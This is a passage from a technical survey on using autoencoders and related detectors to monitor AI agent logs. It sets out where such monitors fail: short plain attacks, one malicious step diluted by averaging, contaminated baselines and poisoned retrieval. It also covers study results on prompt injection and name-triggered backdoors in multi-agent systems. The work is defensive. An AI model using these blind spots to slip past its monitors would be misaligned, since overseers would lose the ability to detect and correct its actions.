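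Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the training data. Moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits under the CIFAR-10 model.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, linked the effect to complexity more directly. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They then measured each image's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below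 −0.9, so file size alone would have ranked the images in almost the same order as the model did.

Glow's likelihood detected noise with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC was 0.083 for house numbers and 0.001 for handwritten digits, both far worse than chance. When Serrà and colleagues corrected the score for compressed size, the AUROC rose to 0.950 for house numbers and 1.000 for digits, which is good evidence that complexity caused most of the reversal. The correction did little for unfamiliar images about as complex as the training data. With another model, PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs, rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

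### From likelihood to reconstruction error

A plain autoencoder has no likelihood, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. Glow's likelihood includes a term for how much the model stretches the space around an input, which has no counterpart in reconstruction error. The VAE is closer. Its training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x|z) − penalty

The penalty grows when the bottleneck values z are unlike those the model expects, and a plain autoencoder lacks it. The other term measures reconstruction. If the decoder's output is the centre of a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², then

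log p(x|z) = −n E(x) / (2σ²) + constant

where n is the number of features. This is the reconstruction error E with its sign reversed and its scale changed, so findings about this term carry over.

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* that a VAE trained on pictures of clothing reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothes. The model stores an image at several levels, from fine detail to overall content. Their explanation is that the lowest levels learn generic features, such as edges, that both collections share. To check this, they trained a second model on digits and compared the features that the two models extracted from the same images. Features from the early layers correlated strongly, and those from the later layers less so.

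When Havtorn and colleagues withheld the fine detail and reconstructed digits from the upper levels only, the results looked more like clothes. A score that compares the full model with this restricted version separated digits from clothes with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.268 for the ordinary likelihood bound. A model trained on digits easily detected clothes. Havtorn and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complex data learns a wide range of low-level features, which are enough to describe simpler data.

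In an agent's log, the equivalent of an edge in an image might be a common short run of calls, such as listing a directory and then opening a file. Most attacks contain such runs, so an autoencoder trained on varied work may reconstruct much of an attack correctly. This effect is probably weaker in an autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck, which usually has room for far less detail than the lowest level of a hierarchical VAE.

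The explanation based on spread holds exactly for a linear autoencoder. Halving a session's deviations from the mean halves every discrepancy in its reconstruction, so the error falls to a quarter. For example, the session with 12 reads and 6 writes has an error of 9, and one halfway between it and the mean, with 11 reads and 8 writes, has an error of 2.25. So if unfamiliar sessions have the same mean as normal ones but vary less in the directions that the bottleneck discards, their average error will be lower.

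Complexity doesn't account for every missed anomaly. Yamaç and colleagues tested a detector that missed most of the 1s but caught nearly all the 0s, although both digits are simple. In 2026, they still described the causes of such failures as insufficiently understood.

According to a later explanation, very low errors may be suspicious too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out that the most likely inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. Their test checks whether the likelihoods of new inputs match those of normal data, so it can flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. However, Serrà and colleagues note that the test needs a batch of inputs of the same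 type, whereas an operator usually has to judge one session. An alarm for low errors would also flag the many legitimate sessions that are short and plain.

### Short attacks and long days at work

*The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in a security setting. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes across the internet. A misconfigured router can cause a disorderly burst of route changes, but a large power failure can stop routers from sending updates, which makes the record simpler. The paper argues that LSTM autoencoders fail on real outages because the method assumes that anomalies are complex. For agents, the equivalent would be an intruder who stops the agent's work or switches off part of its logging.

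Long sessions have the opposite problem, because a recurrent autoencoder compresses a session of any length into a state of fixed size. Suppose each step is a vector of 384 numbers and the state has 128. A 5-step session then has 15 input numbers for each number in the state, and a 50-step session has 150. The longer session loses more detail, so its error is higher even if every step is legitimate. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports this effect in a detector for AI agents.

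In agent logs, short, plain attacks should therefore tend to have low errors and long legitimate sessions high ones. An operator can check for this without any attack data by measuring how strongly the error on normal sessions correlates with their length or the compressed size of their logs. If the correlation is strong, many alarms will only mark long sessions. A test in which attacked sessions are longer than normal ones would overstate the detector's ability, because the detector could score well by measuring length.

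### One bad step in fifty

Splitting a long session into steps avoids some of this, but the designer still has to combine the steps. A common shortcut is to average their embeddings into one vector and feed that to the autoencoder. Suppose a session has 50 steps, with 49 at the centre of normal behaviour and one at a distance d from it. The average is only d/50 from the centre, so its squared distance is d²/2500.

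Ordinary steps also vary. If they vary independently and their squared distance from the centre is 1 on average, the average of 50 steps has a typical squared distance of 1/50, or 0.02. A malicious step with d = 3 adds 9/2500, or 0.0036. That 18% rise would be easy to miss. Scored alone, the same step has a squared distance of 9, nine times the usual value. d would have to be about 7 to double the typical squared distance of the average.

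Advani tried averaging with three standard detectors, including a VAE, on agent trajectories into which a language model had inserted one to three invalid steps. None had an F1 score above 0.69. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are. Advani blames the averaging, but the detectors also didn't use the order of the steps or the user's task. Advani's printed examples of altered trajectories have only four and six steps, so averaging would dilute an invalid step much more in a session of 50.

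The alternative is to score each step and take the maximum. This gives every normal step its own chance to cause a false alarm. If 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold and steps are independent, a normal session of 50 steps raises an alarm with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

To reduce false alarms to 1% of normal 50-step sessions, an operator must set the threshold so high that only about one normal step in 5,000 exceeds it. The operator would need logs from a hundred such sessions to expect one step with an error that high. The same threshold would flag about 4% of normal 200-step sessions, so longer sessions would still be more likely to cause false alarms.

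Whether a session's average or maximum step score works better depends on the attack. Suppose the scores of normal steps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the operator sets both methods to flag 1% of normal 50-step sessions. The threshold is then 0.33σ above the mean for the average score and 3.54σ above it for the maximum.

| Attack on a session of 50 steps | Flagged by the average score | Flagged by the maximum score |
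|---|---|---|
| One step raised by 6σ | 7% | 99% |
| All 50 steps raised by 0.5σ | 89% | 6% |

A session's maximum reconstruction error is much better than its average at catching a single strange command, while the average is better at catching a session that is slightly off throughout. An operator could use both, but would have to split the allowed false alarms between them.

### An intruder in the training data

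All these examples assume that the training sessions were clean, but an attack may already be under way when the operator collects them. According to *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data* (2025), most deep anomaly detectors still assume clean data and are highly vulnerable to contamination. In the OpenAI incident, for example, a baseline learned from the package store's traffic in June 2026 would have included the agents' notes to one another as normal behaviour.

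Merrill and Eskandarian (2020) warn in *Modified Autoencoder Training and Scoring for Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that an autoencoder with enough capacity and training time will reliably reconstruct the anomalies in its training data. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) observed this in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, where they trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 0, with 2s making up 5% of the training set. At first the error fell much faster on the 0s, but after a few hundred passes through the data it was falling faster on the 2s. When training converged, after more than 4,000 passes, the network reconstructed both digits equally well.

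Their explanation is that, with squared error, each training example pulls on the network's output in proportion to its current discrepancy. If 95 normal images and 5 anomalies all start with a discrepancy of 2, the normal images pull with a total strength of 190 and the anomalies with 10, so the network learns the normal ones. Once the normal images' discrepancy falls to 0.1, their total pull is 9.5. If the anomalies are still at 2, their total pull of 10 is now slightly larger than that of the normal images.

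Stopping training early keeps the anomalies' errors high, but Beggel and colleagues found that after 100 or 1,000 passes the network still couldn't accurately reconstruct the normal images, the 0s. A smaller network also reconstructs normal images less well, so the threshold has to rise.

Beggel and colleagues' detection results are harder to interpret. With 0.1% contamination, or about six images, the plain autoencoder had a balanced accuracy of 0.68. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies detected and the share of normal images that raise no alarm, so chance is 0.5. But the autoencoder also scored 0.68 on digits absent from the training set, so contamination can't be the main reason for the weak result. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of training errors, and false alarms increased as training went on. The network had probably partly memorised its training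 images, which pushed the threshold below the errors of many new 0s.

Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, measured the effect on network traffic. They moved attack records into the training data, kept the proportions of the test set fixed and averaged 20 runs. The F1 scores of a plain autoencoder fell on all three of these datasets:

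| Attacks in the training data | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.602 |
| 5% | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.422 |
| 12% | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.234 |

KDDCUP is more than 20 years old, and NSL-KDD is a revised version of it. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is newer, and some of its attacks closely resemble normal traffic, which may be why contamination harms detection more on that dataset. Nkashama and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose the best threshold, so even these scores overstate the detector's performance. Twelve per cent contamination would be a lot for an occasional intrusion, but a compromised tool that an agent uses every day could affect far more of its sessions.

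The harm from contamination depends on more than the share of attacks. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain autoencoder got worse on data from Scania trucks as contamination rose to 46%, but on data from server machines the effect was smaller on average and varied widely between machines. Contamination tended to do more harm when the anomalies were scattered than when they resembled one another, although this explained only 16% of the variation between machines. The experiments increased the share of anomalies by removing normal records, so some of the decline may come from having less normal data to learn from.

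### Rare work that is legitimate

Autoencoders can also fail to learn rare but legitimate behaviour. Suppose an agent prepares quarterly accounts in one of its 1,000 training sessions. That session has a reconstruction error of 9, and the others each have an error of 1. Learning to reconstruct it perfectly would lower the average error by 0.009, while reducing the error of every other session by 1% would lower it by about 0.01. If the network has a narrow bottleneck, training may therefore favour everyday work, and the next quarterly accounts will raise a false alarm.

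A larger network trained for longer can learn the quarterly accounts, but it can also learn a single intrusion. The training data doesn't show which rare session was legitimate, so changing the network's size or training time tends to affect both. Reconstruction error depends on how often a behaviour occurs and how easily the network can represent it. If a compromised tool copies one extra file in every session of the training period, the network has 1,000 examples of the theft and one of the quarterly accounts. It will probably reconstruct the theft accurately and raise an alarm about the accounts.

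## Which repairs to reconstruction-based detection work?

Changing the size or training time of a plain autoencoder tends to trade missed attacks for false alarms, so researchers have changed the design. Some restrict what the decoder can use for reconstruction or add a second anomaly score, and others change the training objective. Most of these repairs improved detection on the data their inventors chose. One of the largest gains came from adding a search during training for anomalies the autoencoder would miss. Older, simpler detectors catch some kinds of anomalies that autoencoders miss, and on general data they often do as well as an autoencoder.

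### Building only from stored patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory is a list of N vectors mᵢ, each as long as the bottleneck vector z, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights. The decoder never receives z itself. It receives a mixture of the stored vectors that most resemble z:

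wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ)), ẑ = Σᵢ ŵᵢ mᵢ

Here cos is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To get the weights ŵᵢ, the network sets the smallest wᵢ to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The loss over M training records is

L = (1/M) Σ ( |x − x̂|² + α H ), H = −Σᵢ ŵᵢ log ŵᵢ

The entropy H is lowest when one stored vector has all the weight, so this term pushes the network to use only a few stored vectors. Gong and colleagues set α to 0.0002.

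The memory should work well against extreme volumes, because a weighted average of stored vectors cannot fall outside their range. Suppose the document agent's memory decodes to sessions between (5, 5) and (15, 15), and the decoder is linear. For the session with 500 reads and 500 writes, the decoder returns at most (15, 15), so the error is at least 485², or 235,225. But a legitimate busy session at (25, 25) now has an error of at least 100. Mixtures of two jobs also remain a problem. If one stored vector decodes to a billing session (40, 0) and another to a newsletter session (0, 40), averaging them with equal weights reconstructs (20, 20) exactly.

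Gong and colleagues measured modest gains. On handwritten digits, with one digit as normal and the others as anomalies, the average AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975. On the KDDCUP network records, F1 rose from 0.934 to 0.964. However, they followed earlier work in treating records labelled "attack" as the normal class, since attacks outnumber ordinary traffic in that dataset. Their detector therefore learned what attacks look like and flagged everything else, the reverse of what an intrusion detector should do.

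Bouman and Heskes object that a memory severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct and makes it harder to train. In *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) saw poorer reconstruction in surveillance video, where the memory network distorted some normal parts of the picture as well as the anomalies. Part of the benefit may be available without a memory. On one video dataset, Gong and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.941 with the full memory, but a plain autoencoder with a penalty on large bottleneck values reached 0.929.

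### Checking the position in the bottleneck

A cheaper repair leaves the autoencoder alone and asks how far z lies from its usual values. This targets records that the network reconstructs well even though they are far from the training data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added the two scores together:

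D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

score(x) = D(z) / s₁ + E(x) / s₂

In this formula, μ is the mean of the training records' bottleneck vectors and Σ is their covariance, a table of how the values vary together. The constants s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of D and E on normal records held back from training, and they keep either score from dominating. When the bottleneck is a single number, D is the number of standard deviations between z and the mean. If z has a standard deviation of 3 in the document agent's normal sessions, the session with 500 reads and 500 writes has D = 490/3, or about 163.

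Denouden and colleagues trained on one digit at a time, and the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC for the digit 8 rose from 0.778 to 0.836. It hardly changed for 1, and it fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5.

The combined score was also less sensitive to the width of the bottleneck, which matters to a defender who has no attacks to tune the width on. With 0 as the normal digit, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.972 and 0.995 at every width tested from 2 to 128, while the reconstruction error alone ranged from 0.854 to 0.989. At a width of 512, adding the distance made detection worse.

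A single mean does not suit an agent with several jobs. If half the sessions are billing and half are newsletters, the mean lies midway between the two groups, at (20, 20). A session at that point looks as normal as possible, because its distance and its error are both 0. Denouden and colleagues left the case of several normal classes to future work.

Zong, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, fitted several clusters instead of one. Their model joins z and the reconstruction error into one vector v and estimates how densely normal records fill the space around it:

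score(v) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(v; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each N is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster with its own mean and covariance, and πₖ is the share of records in cluster k. A session halfway between two tight clusters has low density, so it gets a high score. Zong and colleagues trained the autoencoder and the clusters together and reported F1 scores up to 14% higher than those of earlier detectors.

Later comparisons were less favourable. On KDDCUP, Gong and colleagues found an F1 of 0.937 for the mixture model and 0.934 for a plain autoencoder. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained detectors on nine digits and tested them on the tenth. The mixture model's average AUROC was 0.423, worse than chance, compared with 0.677 for a plain autoencoder.

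Bouman and Heskes conclude from their plots that distance and density in the bottleneck do not always reveal anomalies, because anomalies can lie close to normal data there. For example, their well-reconstructed blend of a 0 and a 1 came from where the two classes meet, so a density score had no empty gap to detect. Monitoring an agent whose jobs have no clear boundaries between them would probably run into the same problem.

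### Training against artificial anomalies

Astrid and colleagues gave the network something to fail on. They altered normal records to make artificial anomalies and trained the network to return the unaltered originals. For a normal record x and an altered version x′, whose reconstruction is x̂′, the losses are

L_normal = |x̂ − x|² / n, L_altered = |x̂′ − x|² / n

Astrid and colleagues altered about a fifth of the training clips. In one version they pasted patches from unrelated pictures into surveillance video. In another they skipped frames, so people seemed to move too fast. The table compares the AUROC with that of the memory network on the same three video datasets.

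| Detector | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder (Gong and colleagues) | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.697 |
| With memory (Gong and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.833 | 0.712 |
| Plain autoencoder (Astrid and colleagues) | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.713 |
| Trained on pasted patches | 0.948 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
| Trained on skipped frames | 0.965 | 0.847 | 0.760 |

Autoencoders trained with either kind of artificial anomaly outperformed Gong's memory network on all three datasets. But on ShanghaiTech, Astrid and colleagues' plain autoencoder matched the memory network, so the memory's gain over Gong's own baseline there is no bigger than the difference between the two groups' baselines.

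The failures are more worrying for anyone hoping to catch new attacks, because each network did badly on an anomaly unlike the ones its designers had imagined. The network trained on patches had trouble with a skateboarder, who was abnormal mainly in speed, and the one trained on skipped frames had trouble with someone pushing a stroller at walking pace.

Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, tried to take the guesswork out. A second network proposes a change Δ to each normal record, giving x′ = x + Δ, and training adjusts that network to minimise

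(1/n) ( |x̂′ − x′|² − λ |Δ|² )

The first term is small when the autoencoder reconstructs the altered record accurately, and the second term favours large changes. The second network therefore learns to produce records that are far from normal but that the autoencoder still reconstructs. For the document agent, adding 490 to both counts of the session (10, 10) would be ideal, because the error stays at zero. The autoencoder then trains to return (10, 10) when given (500, 500), the second network trains to find a new weakness, and the two keep alternating.

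Astrid and colleagues report better detection on video, photographs and KDDCUP, again with attacks as the normal class. They used a different value of λ for each type of data, and for video they normally reported the best of five runs. An operator with no attacks to tune on should expect a smaller improvement. Bouman and Heskes call the results promising but point out that nobody measured how much of the gain came from removing blind spots far from the data.

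### Raising the error everywhere else

A plain autoencoder's loss has no term that raises the error on unfamiliar records. The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues adds one by turning the reconstruction error into a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω, Ω = ∫ exp(−E(x)/T) dx

T is a positive constant, and Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training maximises the probability of the M normal records, which means minimising

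L = (1/M) Σᵢ E(xᵢ)/T + log Ω

The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss. Ω grows with the size of the region where the error is low, so it penalizes accurate reconstruction outside the training data. The linear detector for reads and writes has zero error along an endless line, which makes both Ω and the total loss infinite.

We can work out what the new loss would do to that detector. Suppose that in normal sessions z has a standard deviation of 3, and half the difference between reads and writes has a standard deviation of 1. The best linear detector then has T = 2 and returns two-thirds of z instead of all of it, which gives

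E = z²/9 + ((reads − writes)/2)²

The session with 500 reads and 500 writes now has an error of about 26,700, but the error of an ordinary session at (13, 13) also rises, from 0 to 1. This E is the square of the distance D, measured on the two original counts instead of in the bottleneck. For a linear detector, then, the repair amounts to measuring how far a session is from the average one.

For larger networks Ω is usually too hard to calculate, but training needs only the direction in which to adjust the weights:

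∇L = (1/T) ( average ∇E over training records − average ∇E over records drawn from p )

Each training step lowers the reconstruction error on real records and raises it on records drawn from the model's own distribution, which are mostly ones it reconstructs well. Drawing these records is the hard part. Yoon and colleagues first search the bottleneck for values of z that decode to records with low error, then refine the decoded records in small random steps. Bouman and Heskes used a similar search to find their blind spots, but they ran it after training rather than as part of it.

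On the test with nine normal digits and one new one, the average AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.955. For the digit 1, which plain autoencoders handled worst, it rose from 0.131 to 0.919. The method also helped detect simple images. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.175 for a plain autoencoder.

These gains depend on the search. With two standard ways of drawing records instead, the averages on digits were 0.679 and 0.682, about the same as with no repair. The search also adds computation to every training step, and on images Yoon and colleagues had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder first to get decent results. Still, this repair addresses the problem most directly, and Bouman and Heskes cite it as an example of constraining reconstruction beyond the training data.

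### Do simpler detectors do as well?

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a session by its distance from the closest normal sessions on record. If the busiest normal session of the document agent is (15, 15), the session (500, 500) is about 686 away from it. For the agent with two jobs, (20, 20) is about 28 away from both (40, 0) and (0, 40). The detector can catch both sessions because it measures distance from the data directly. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate a record from the rest, with unusual records needing fewer splits.

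*Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) compared 32 detectors on 52 tabular datasets, averaging each detector's results over reasonable settings instead of tuning it. Most of the datasets had global anomalies, which are records in regions that are sparse overall.

| Detector | Mean AUROC, all tables | Mean AUROC, global anomalies |
|---|---|---|
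| Extended isolation forest | 0.773 | 0.824 |
| Distance to k-th nearest neighbour | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| Isolation forest | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| Autoencoder | 0.720 | 0.782 |

No detector's overall lead over the autoencoder was statistically significant. A nearest-neighbour detector did significantly better on 12 tables with local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with nearby records. An agent with one very regular job and one varied job could produce such anomalies. However, the detectors were trained on data that still contained the anomalies, and none of the tables had categories, so the benchmark is only a rough guide to agent logs.

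Comparisons from 2026 give conflicting results. *RangeAD* (2026) is closer to the situation of a defender with clean logs, because it trained its detectors on normal data only. It compared 18 existing detectors on 12 tables. The autoencoder and the isolation forest both ranked in the top three, excluding one detector that was too slow for further tests. The mixture model of Zong and colleagues did not make the top three, so the repaired design ranked below the plain autoencoder.

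In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), an autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.731 on bank marketing records, compared with 0.617 for an isolation forest. But the isolation forest reached 0.964 on denial-of-service attacks from NSL-KDD. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) did not include an autoencoder, but its new detector averaged 0.777 over 47 tables, barely ahead of the 0.762 for the isolation forest, a method from 2008. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still lists isolation forests and nearest neighbours as competitive baselines, although it notes that most of the recent high performers are neural.

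An autoencoder therefore has no general advantage that would justify using it untested. Anyone building one for agent logs should also run an isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour detector on the same features for comparison, which takes little extra work.

### What suits an agent's log

The gains from the repairs come from images, video and network records, so what follows about agent logs is inference. In both repaired and simple detectors, a long text embedding can outweigh a few counts. Suppose a session is described by 10 counts and a text embedding of 384 numbers. If the network completely fails to reconstruct a count that is ten standard deviations from normal, the mean squared error rises by only 100/394, or about 0.25. An isolation forest that picks features at random would split on a count only about one time in 40. A designer can compute separate errors for counts, categories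 and text, then scale each by its normal spread before adding them, as Denouden and colleagues did with their two scores.

Measuring distance in the bottleneck looks like the easiest repair to adopt. The bottleneck holds continuous numbers whatever the log contains, and the operator can add the score to an existing detector without retraining it. For an agent with several jobs, the distance to the nearest stored bottleneck vectors would be safer than the distance to a single mean. Denouden and colleagues considered such a search impractical for many uses because it goes through the training set each time. But 10,000 past sessions with 8 bottleneck values each come to only 80,000 numbers, which a computer can search in well under a second.

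A memory also works in the bottleneck, so it can handle mixed features. It probably suits an agent that repeats a few fixed routines better than a general assistant, whose legitimate new tasks would not resemble anything in the memory.

Artificial anomalies are easy to make from logs by repeating a run of calls, swapping one tool for another or multiplying the bytes sent. But some changes, such as one extra file read, usually leave the session legitimate, and training on such sessions as anomalies would teach the network to reconstruct normal work badly. Learned noise suits logs less well, because a one-hot value of 0.4 does not correspond to any tool and a slightly shifted embedding may not correspond to any text. The normalised autoencoder has the same problem because its search moves records in small continuous steps. It could be used on counts and other quantities alone, but applying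 it to the rest of the log would need a search that edits whole calls.

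## What happened when autoencoders were tried on AI agents?

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained autoencoders on normal records of agent activity and tested them on attacks. The detectors did well when an attack made the agents do a lot of extra work and worse when the agents' routine stayed much the same, roughly as the theory predicts. It is less clear how well they would detect a new kind of attack, because known attacks influenced the features, the bottleneck or the threshold in each study.

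### Interface messages that mislead the user

Some agents design the screen a user sees. They send a structured message listing buttons, forms and data sources, and a program displays them. A message can follow every formatting rule and still do harm, for example if a button labelled "View invoice" deletes an account. *AegisUI* tests whether an autoencoder can detect such messages before they reach the screen.

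The researchers generated 3,000 benign messages for five uses, including booking and online shopping, and altered benign messages to make 1,000 malicious ones. Some of the malicious messages collect passwords or card numbers through an ordinary-looking form, some connect a display to private data, and some put harmless labels on destructive buttons. Others change the order of approval steps or overload the screen with filler components.

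A program turned each message into 18 numbers. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 2,400 benign messages and tested it on 200 malicious and 600 benign ones. For comparison, they also ran an isolation forest and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees trained on labelled examples.

| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 600) | AUROC |
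|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Labelled attacks and benign messages | 148 | 3 | 0.952 |
| Autoencoder | Benign messages only | 147 | 39 | 0.863 |
| Isolation forest | Both kinds, without labels | 87 | 28 | 0.822 |

The autoencoder caught almost as many attacks as the random forest, but with 13 times as many false alarms. The random forest had trained on examples of all five attacks, though, so its result doesn't show how well it would detect a new one. The isolation forest did much worse than the autoencoder, but a quarter of its training messages were attacks, so the comparison isn't fair.

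The autoencoder's false positive rate on 600 benign messages was 6.5%, slightly above the 5% that its threshold allowed on the training data. I would expect a network to do somewhat worse on new examples, but with a sample of this size the difference could also be chance.

The researchers tried three widths for the bottleneck. With 16 units, the network reconstructed both attacks and benign messages well, which made them hard to tell apart. This is close to the copying problem, since 16 numbers can hold almost everything in an input of 18. With 4 units, it reconstructed even benign messages badly, and the researchers report too many false positives. But a threshold at the 95th percentile rises with the benign errors, so one would expect missed attacks instead. The researchers chose 8 units. A defender with only benign messages could have noticed that 4 units were too few, but could not have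 told from the errors on those messages that 16 were too many.

The features were also designed with knowledge of the attacks. One counts words such as "password" and "credit card", which the phishing messages add. Another measures the share of components that pair a harmless label with a destructive action, which is almost exactly what the relabelling attack produces. A new kind of attack would probably have no feature of its own, so it could raise the reconstruction error only by changing the values of existing features.

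Results by attack type were published only for the random forest, which caught every message stuffed with filler components and did worst on relabelled buttons. An average message has about 20 components, so a single relabelled button scores only 0.05 on the feature meant to catch it. The autoencoder uses the same 18 features, so this dilution probably affects it too. Its result on the filler attack would have been informative, because its ReLU units can in principle reconstruct the extreme values this attack produces, and it could then miss the attack.

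### Logs from teams of agents

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) monitored applications in which several agents work together, such as one where three agents plan a trip. They recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and trained separate detectors for each. In the main tests, the agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

They used three autoencoders:

- The execution detector reads 35 numbers for each agent's turn, including its duration, the number of tokens it used and how many of its tool calls failed. It is an LSTM autoencoder.
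- The text detector is also an LSTM autoencoder. It reads an embedding of 384 numbers for each piece of text that the language model produced.
- The combined detector takes the bottleneck vectors of the other two, joins them and passes the result through a third autoencoder, which has linear layers.

If z₁ is the bottleneck vector for execution and z₂ the one for text, the combined score is the mean squared difference between (z₁, z₂) and its reconstruction.

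The tests covered five attacks and two faults of the language model itself, made-up answers and bias. Three of the attacks add text to the user's request. The first adds false information, the second forces the agent to produce badly formatted output so that it wastes time and tokens, and the third adds a backdoor, an instruction that takes effect only for an agent with a certain name. The fourth attack plants instructions on a web page, and the fifth poisons the database the agents search.

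Solomon and colleagues compared their detectors with LogBERT, a network trained to fill in hidden entries in normal sequences of log events, and with GPT-4o, used to judge each agent's inputs and outputs. Half the test sessions were normal, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Fault or attack | Execution | Text | Combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.506 | 0.574 |
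| Bias | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.508 | 0.907 |
| False information in the request | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.574 | 0.750 |
| Wasted time and tokens | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.881 | 0.637 | 0.744 |
| Backdoor | 0.589 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.505 | 0.622 |
| Instructions on a web page | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.547 |
| Poisoned database | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.797 |
| Average accuracy | 0.707 | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.706 |
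| Average false positive rate | 0.376 | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.557 | 0.403 |

The text detector alone was slightly more accurate on average than the combined detector and raised fewer false alarms, so adding the execution data in this way didn't help overall. Solomon and colleagues nevertheless describe the combined detector as the most stable. Even the text detector flagged about a quarter of normal sessions. The autoencoders were much faster than the judges. The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds to make a decision, while the fastest judge took more than 8 seconds.

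The combined detector got its best result, an F1 of 0.941, on instructions planted in a web page. This may reflect the particular attack more than prompt injection in general. The page led the agent through one deceptive link after another, which added a lot of extra activity to the attacked sessions. LogBERT, which uses only the sequence of events, scored even higher. An injection that made the agent send one extra email would change the log much less.

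The attack that wasted time and tokens produced a lot of extra activity, and the execution detector caught every instance of the attack. This fits the prediction that a recurrent autoencoder cannot reconstruct unlimited values. The backdoor attack changed what the agent wrote but had little effect on how much work it did. The detector caught only 58% of the backdoor attacks and wrongly flagged 40% of normal sessions.

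### Why the combined detector missed the poisoned database

On the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged 61% of attacked sessions and 65% of normal ones. This is slightly worse than chance, partly because searching a poisoned database involves the same steps as searching a clean one. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes the same difficulty with stolen data. An agent that recalls a stored deadline and emails it to its team performs the same operations as one that recalls a secret and emails it to an attacker. Only the recipient's address differs, and a detector given only the operations cannot use it.

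This explains why the execution detector failed, but not why the combined detector did worse than the text detector, which had an accuracy of 0.715 on the same sessions. The combined detector's design suggests two possible reasons.

The combined score ignores the reconstruction errors of the first two autoencoders, so a poisoned session that the text autoencoder reconstructs badly raises the score only if the session's bottleneck vector is also unusual.

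The other possible explanation is that the network simply copies its input. In this application the joined vector has 96 numbers, and the combined autoencoder's bottleneck also has 96, so nothing forces the network to compress. Solomon and colleagues tuned the design to minimise the error on normal sessions, which tends to favour wide bottlenecks. In *AegisUI*, the 16-unit trial would have led to the same mistake if the researchers had looked only at benign messages. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the combined detector was the most accurate of the three on made-up answers, where its bottleneck was wider than its input (128 numbers against 80).

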